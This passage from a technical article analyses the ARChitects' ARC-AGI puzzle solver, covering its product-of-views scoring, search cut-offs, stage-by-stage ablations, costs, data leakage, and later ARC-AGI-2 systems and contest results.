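The equation follows from taking the logarithm of P̄, which turns the product into an average of logarithms minus log *Z*, and substituting the result into the definition of the divergence. *Z* can't exceed 1 because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers. *Z* is the sum of the geometric means for all answers, and the ordinary averages sum to exactly 1 because each view's probabilities do.

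The theorem doesn't cover the best single view, which may well beat the combination. It also gives no reason to choose the product over the sum. Ranking by the sum is the same as ranking by the plain average of the probabilities, and the error of that average also can't exceed the average error of the single views. This is because −log is convex, so the negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms.

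Either method can give the correct answer more probability than the other does, as candidates A and B show. Suppose the rest of the probability in each view goes to a third answer, C. After division by *Z*, the product gives B 44% and A 25%, while the plain average gives B 32% and A 37%, so the better method depends on which answer is correct. The product's advantage over the sum is therefore an experimental finding about this model and these puzzles. The product probably does better because correct answers seldom get a very low probability in any view, while wrong ones often do.

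### Choosing the cut-off

A lower cut-off finds more correct answers, but it also adds wrong ones and takes longer. The system solved 70.0% of the tasks in 14 hours with a 20% cut-off, and 71.6% in just under 21 hours with a 9% cut-off. At 0.5%, the search found the correct answer to 83.5% of the tasks, but the system solved only 71.8%, after almost 135 hours. It solved about half a task more than at 9% and took more than six times as long. The times include test-time training and scoring for all 400 tasks.

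The model assigns a low probability to most of the additional correct answers in every view used in the search, which probably explains why few of them win the final comparison. Franzen and colleagues found that probability cutoffs between 5% and 20% were a reasonable compromise, and chose 9% because the search then took about as long as greedy decoding.

On Kaggle, the ARChitects got better results with higher cut-offs, up to 20%, which also saved time. They report that the winning system used 17%. The best values on the public evaluation tasks had been lower, but the team couldn't tune the cut-off properly for the hidden tasks.

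## Checking the results: what each stage adds, and how the method does on harder tasks

The ICML version solves 71.6% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Franzen and colleagues also measured how far it gets with only some of its stages, adding them one at a time:

| Stage added | What the program submits | 8B model | 3B Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training only | Two random samples | 18.3% | 14.9% |
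| Test-time training | Two random samples | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| 16 views | The two most probable of 16 answers, one from each view | 62.5% | 52.9% |
| Product scoring | The two of those 16 with the highest product | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| DFS, 9% cut-off | The two DFS candidates with the highest product | 71.6% | 61.4% |

Test-time training adds the most, about 26 points for each model. The views add 18 points for the larger model and 12 for the Llama. DFS adds 4 points for the larger model but only 1.9 points, or about eight tasks, for the Llama.

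These gains depend on the order of the stages. Product scoring would add nothing to the first two rows, because the program has two answers and two attempts there, so it submits both regardless of their scores. DFS finds more of the correct answers, but this helps little unless the scoring can pick them out. When the program ranked candidates by their highest probability in any scoring view, DFS solved 63.5% of the tasks and greedy decoding 63.3%. With product scoring, DFS led by 4 points.

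The third row also changes two things at once. The program gets 16 answers to choose from instead of two, and the model works on the task in different orientations and colours. A run with 16 samples from the original view would separate the two effects. Both rounds of training also use augmented tasks, so augmentation contributes even to the first row's score. The table has no row for the full system without test-time training, so the 26 points show only what that training adds to a model that submits two random samples.

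### Two cents per task

Franzen and colleagues put the cost at about 2 cents per task. The 400 tasks took 20 hours 50 minutes on one RTX 4090, which comes to $7.50, or 1.9 cents per task, at the team's assumed price of 36 cents an hour. Test-time training took about 5 hours 40 minutes of the run and the search took 9 hours 32 minutes, which leaves a little over five and a half hours for scoring.

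The figure leaves out the first training, which took 98 hours on an H100. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would add $196, or 49 cents per task if spread over these 400 tasks. The figure also leaves out the team's experiments, for which the cloud company Lambda supplied a server with eight H100s.

For comparison, Franzen and colleagues cite $17 per task for OpenAI's o3, which solved 82.8% of the public evaluation tasks. That figure doesn't include training either, but o3 is a general model whose training cost is spread over many other uses, while the ARChitects' model can only do grid puzzles.

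Two cents per task is no longer especially cheap. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that solves 29.5% of the same tasks in 0.85 seconds each on an H200, a data-centre GPU. The ICML version of the ARChitects' system solves more than twice as many, but takes about three minutes per task on a slower GPU.

### Leakage, and public against private scores

The 2024 report has a similar main score, 72.5 out of 100 public evaluation tasks, but its model had trained on the other 300. Although the model had never seen the 100 test tasks, tasks from the same collection may well share ideas. Franzen and colleagues call this "conceptual leakage", and they trained the ICML model on Re-ARC alone to reduce it.

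It is hard to tell how much the leakage helped. The Llama model gives the closest comparison, because it made 368 passes over the Re-ARC tasks in both papers. It scored 63.5% with the extra puzzles in its training data and 61.4% without them, but the first score comes from only 100 tasks, so chance alone could explain the difference. The system without the extra puzzles also trained a separate adapter for each task, which probably raised its score and hid some of the loss from leaving the puzzles out.

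Training on Re-ARC also doesn't rule out leakage through the base model. The public tasks and their answers have been online since 2019, and Nvidia's pre-training text may include them. If so, the model seems to have memorized few of them, since it solved only 18.3% before test-time training.

The ICML version scored 71.6% on the public tasks, while the Kaggle version scored 53.5% on the harder private tasks, so the 18-point difference doesn't show how much the method improved. The team also chose settings such as the 9% cut-off using the same 400 public tasks, which may have raised the ICML score slightly. The ICML paper doesn't report a score on the private tasks, which would allow a direct comparison with the Kaggle version. For human comparison, it reports that the average person scores 60.2% on the public tasks.

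### ConceptARC and Sudoku

To check for overfitting, Franzen and colleagues ran the ICML version on ConceptARC with the same settings, and it solved 73.3% of the tasks. This model hadn't trained on ConceptARC, so the score is good evidence that the settings suit more than one set of puzzles, although the puzzles have the same format and style.

Sudoku is less similar to ARC. The team took the three-billion-parameter Llama, already trained on ARC puzzles, and fine-tuned it on 128,000 Sudokus. They left out test-time training because every Sudoku has the same rules, so there is nothing new to learn from each puzzle. With a 1% cut-off and a single attempt, the system solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles. Whenever the search found the correct grid, ranking by the product put it first, so the system failed only when the search missed the correct grid. A wrong Sudoku grid breaks a rule, and the model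 can detect that more easily in a finished grid than while writing the first row.

The paper compares the 53% with less than 3% for leading language models on "comparable benchmarks". The comparison is loose because the benchmark it cites consists of Sudoku variants, and the general models had not first been trained on 128,000 puzzles. The experiment supports using the search and scoring outside ARC, but it provides no evidence about test-time training.

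### Rerunning the 2024 system on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes its tasks as combining several interacting rules, requiring steps that build on earlier ones, making a rule depend on a cue in the grid, or defining a symbol's meaning within the task. The median input grid in the public evaluation set has 361 cells, compared with 100 in the training set.

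The 2025 contest gave entrants four Nvidia L4 cards for 12 hours. Each run covered 240 hidden tasks, an average of 12 minutes on one card per task. Scores on the semi-private half of the tasks appeared on the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the private half determined the prizes.

Guillermo Barbadillo adapted the ARChitects' notebook to the new hardware within days of the contest's start. Based on ARC Prize's documentation, he expected a score of about 2.5%, but his first successful submission scored 7%. In his ironbar notes, he attributes the difference to splitting the tasks among four GPUs instead of two, so that each adapter had half as many rules to learn. That is plausible, given the results of using separate adapters elsewhere. But with 120 tasks, 2.5% is about three tasks and 7% is about eight, so luck could explain part of the gap. None of his other settings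 beat 7%, and half of his submissions ran out of time.

The cut-off had a large effect on speed. Barbadillo timed four runs at each setting, and later, with one adapter per task, tried several cut-offs on the public evaluation set, as his ironbar notes on that system record:

| Cut-off | Slowest of the four timed runs | Later system: score | Later system: total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 492 s | 10.7% | 5.5 h |
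| 17% | 309 s | 10.1% | 4.1 h |
| 25% | 259 s | 9.3% | 3.7 h |
| 35% | 235 s | 10.1% | 3.3 h |
| 50% | 191 s | not tested | not tested |
| None | not tested | 11.4% | 5.5 h |

(The notes give no unit for the first set of timings, but seconds fit the rest.)

Barbadillo thinks the program falls back on greedy decoding when no cut-off is set. If so, greedy decoding took as long as DFS with a 10% cut-off, much as in the ICML paper, and scored at least as well. The best and worst scores differ by only 2.1 points, or two to three tasks, which is less than the variation he saw from changing only the random seed. So these runs show no benefit from DFS on ARC-AGI-2, but they are too noisy to rule one out.

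The same noise affects his trials of longer training, higher adapter ranks and other learning rates. He wrote that the noise "probably invalidates" his earlier conclusions, and decided to stop submitting until he made progress on the public tasks. Reassuringly, a configuration that scored 10.17% on the leaderboard scored 10.6% on the public evaluation set.

### Two successors in 2025

The ARChitects first tried to improve their old design. They started from the stronger model behind their late 2024 run and trained an adapter for each task. To speed up the search, the program guessed the next 16 to 32 tokens and had the model check them all in one run, which made the search 4.7 times faster. Reusing stored results made scoring 5.8 times faster. The team used the saved time to search with a cut-off of 7% instead of 17% and to score with 32 views instead of eight. In August 2025 this system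 reached 16.94% on the public leaderboard.

The ARChitects decided that this wasn't enough. Some of the new tasks require trying an arrangement, seeing that it fails and changing it, which the old model couldn't do. So they switched to LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion model that starts with every cell of the answer hidden and predicts all of them together. The program then feeds the prediction back in, marks every cell as open to improvement and runs the model again, 102 times in all. It submits the two grids that came up most often.

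The new system kept test-time training and augmentation, with a new view at each round of refinement, but dropped DFS and product scoring. The new model needs the size of the answer grid before it starts, so the team trained a second model to predict it, and that model was right only about 85% of the time. Given the correct size, the system solved about 30.5% of the public evaluation tasks. The final entry scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard and, according to ARC Prize, 16.5% on the private tasks, which earned second place.

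Nvidia's team, NVARC, kept the 2024 design and won with 24.03%. Its model was half as large, at four billion parameters, but it trained on 3.26 million examples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, whereas the ICML version used about 480,000 examples of 400 rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that the released program trains a rank-256 adapter for each task on 128 augmented copies of the demonstrations, runs DFS on 16 views with a 20% cut-off, and scores each candidate under eight new views.

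The final score differs slightly from the ARChitects':

score(*s*) = hits(*s*) − average of −ln P̂ⱼ(*s*) over the eight views

Here hits(*s*) is the number of times the search found the answer. The second part alone would rank candidates in the same order as the product. One extra hit makes up for a geometric mean probability that is lower by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so the formula combines product scoring with a vote.

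NVARC's win shows that the ARChitects' 2024 design could still beat the team's replacement for it. The reason is unclear because the two entries differed in model, data and method.

### How far the grid model goes

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports results for NVARC's released model on the 120 semi-private tasks, under the contest's limits. The model averaged 28.96 over four runs. After further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, it averaged 31.72 over 22 runs. Better scheduling on the four GPUs brought the average to 33.06 over five runs. Repeated runs of the same setup typically differ by about two points, so this last gain could be noise.

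Adding more synthetic puzzles didn't help. The two researchers built 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules and checked that the rules behaved differently from one another. A model trained on these and the real tasks scored 28.61. None of the models trained on synthetic puzzles from this or other generators beat the one trained only on the real tasks. NVARC's model had already been trained on roughly 94,000 synthetic puzzles, so these results show only the effect of adding more. The new puzzles also differed from those in ARC-AGI-2. For example, every input had six colours, and most outputs were smaller than their inputs.

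The same study reports the closest result to the row missing from the ICML table. NVARC's model scored 10.42 without test-time training or search, with a larger model choosing between sampled answers. That is 18.5 points below the full system, but this single run dropped several stages at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger paired NVARC with a program search that uses no neural network. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, about 2.6 points above the average for NVARC's model alone. The gain is promising but not conclusive, because scores differ by two points from run to run.

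Open reasoning models, which write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, scored much higher than all of these results on the same hardware. Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.03, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, scored 56.67. Neither was trained on the individual test tasks. Both could write a Python program for the rule and check it by running it on the demonstrations, which the ARChitects' system can't do.

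Size alone doesn't explain the gap. Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to write the answer grid without reasoning first, and it scored 2.08. The much smaller NVARC model also writes grids directly, but it had far more training on puzzles and uses test-time training, views and search.

### The 2026 contest

In its last year with ARC-AGI-2, the contest set a target of 85% on the private tasks, within Kaggle's limits, and four teams passed it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier.

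The winning systems are open source and run offline, but Faisal doesn't describe how they work. The article credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which doesn't tell us whether the winners trained on each task, searched for candidates or compared views. Judging by the score, the 2024 system is far behind the best offline solvers, but it's unclear how much of its method they kept.

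### Whether the model needs to have read text

The ARChitects started from a model pre-trained on text. Several newer systems start from random weights instead, so any skill they have comes from puzzles.

CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle alone. The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million parameters and improves its answer by processing it repeatedly; *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents a revised version. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trains a small transformer on all the puzzles together, including the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks. The network uses a learned vector for each puzzle to identify which rule to apply. This takes less compute than the separate adapters the ARChitects used for the same problem. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats the grids as pictures and trains an image model, VARC, also with test-time training.

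| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, as reported by ARC Prize | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| VARC | 60.4% | not given |
| ICML version, pre-trained on text | 71.6% | not given |

VARC comes within about 11 points of the ICML version on ARC-AGI-1, so a system can reach most of that score without any text. Vakde's cost of 67 cents also includes all of the training, which took an hour and a half on one RTX 5090.

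The table can't show how much pre-training contributes to the 71.6%, because the systems differ in size, data and method. A direct test would be to run the ARChitects' whole procedure on the same eight-billion-parameter network with random starting weights. A system trained "from scratch" can still depend on language models, because they wrote some of the puzzle collections now in use, such as ARC-Heavy.

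On ARC-AGI-2, the small models in the table score below 10%. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. Nguyen and Trinh's best run with NVARC's model, which is about 50 times as large and was pretrained on text, scored 34.86%.
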